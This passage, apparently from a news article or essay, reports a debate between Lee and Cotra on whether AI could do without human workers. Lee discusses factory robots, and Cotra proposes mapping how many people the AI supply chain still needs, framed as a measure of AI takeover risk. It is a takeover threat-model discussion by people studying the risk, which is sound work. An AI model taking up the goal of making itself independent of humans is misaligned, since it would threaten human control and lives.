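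They disagree about specialised machines. Lee sees humanoids as the early warning that AI could do without human workers. He expects companies to prefer cheaper robots bolted to the floor, with a person to bring parts and fix breakdowns. In his view, a world with many robots but few humanoids would therefore still need people. Most factory robots in China are of this kind. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes them as fixed, single-purpose machines.

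Cotra wants somebody to map the whole AI supply chain, including how much of the work still needs a person at power stations and at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. She would count any machine that takes over a step. The map would give an estimate of how many people could die without AI output falling, which researchers could update every year. For takeover risk, she wants to know whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today.
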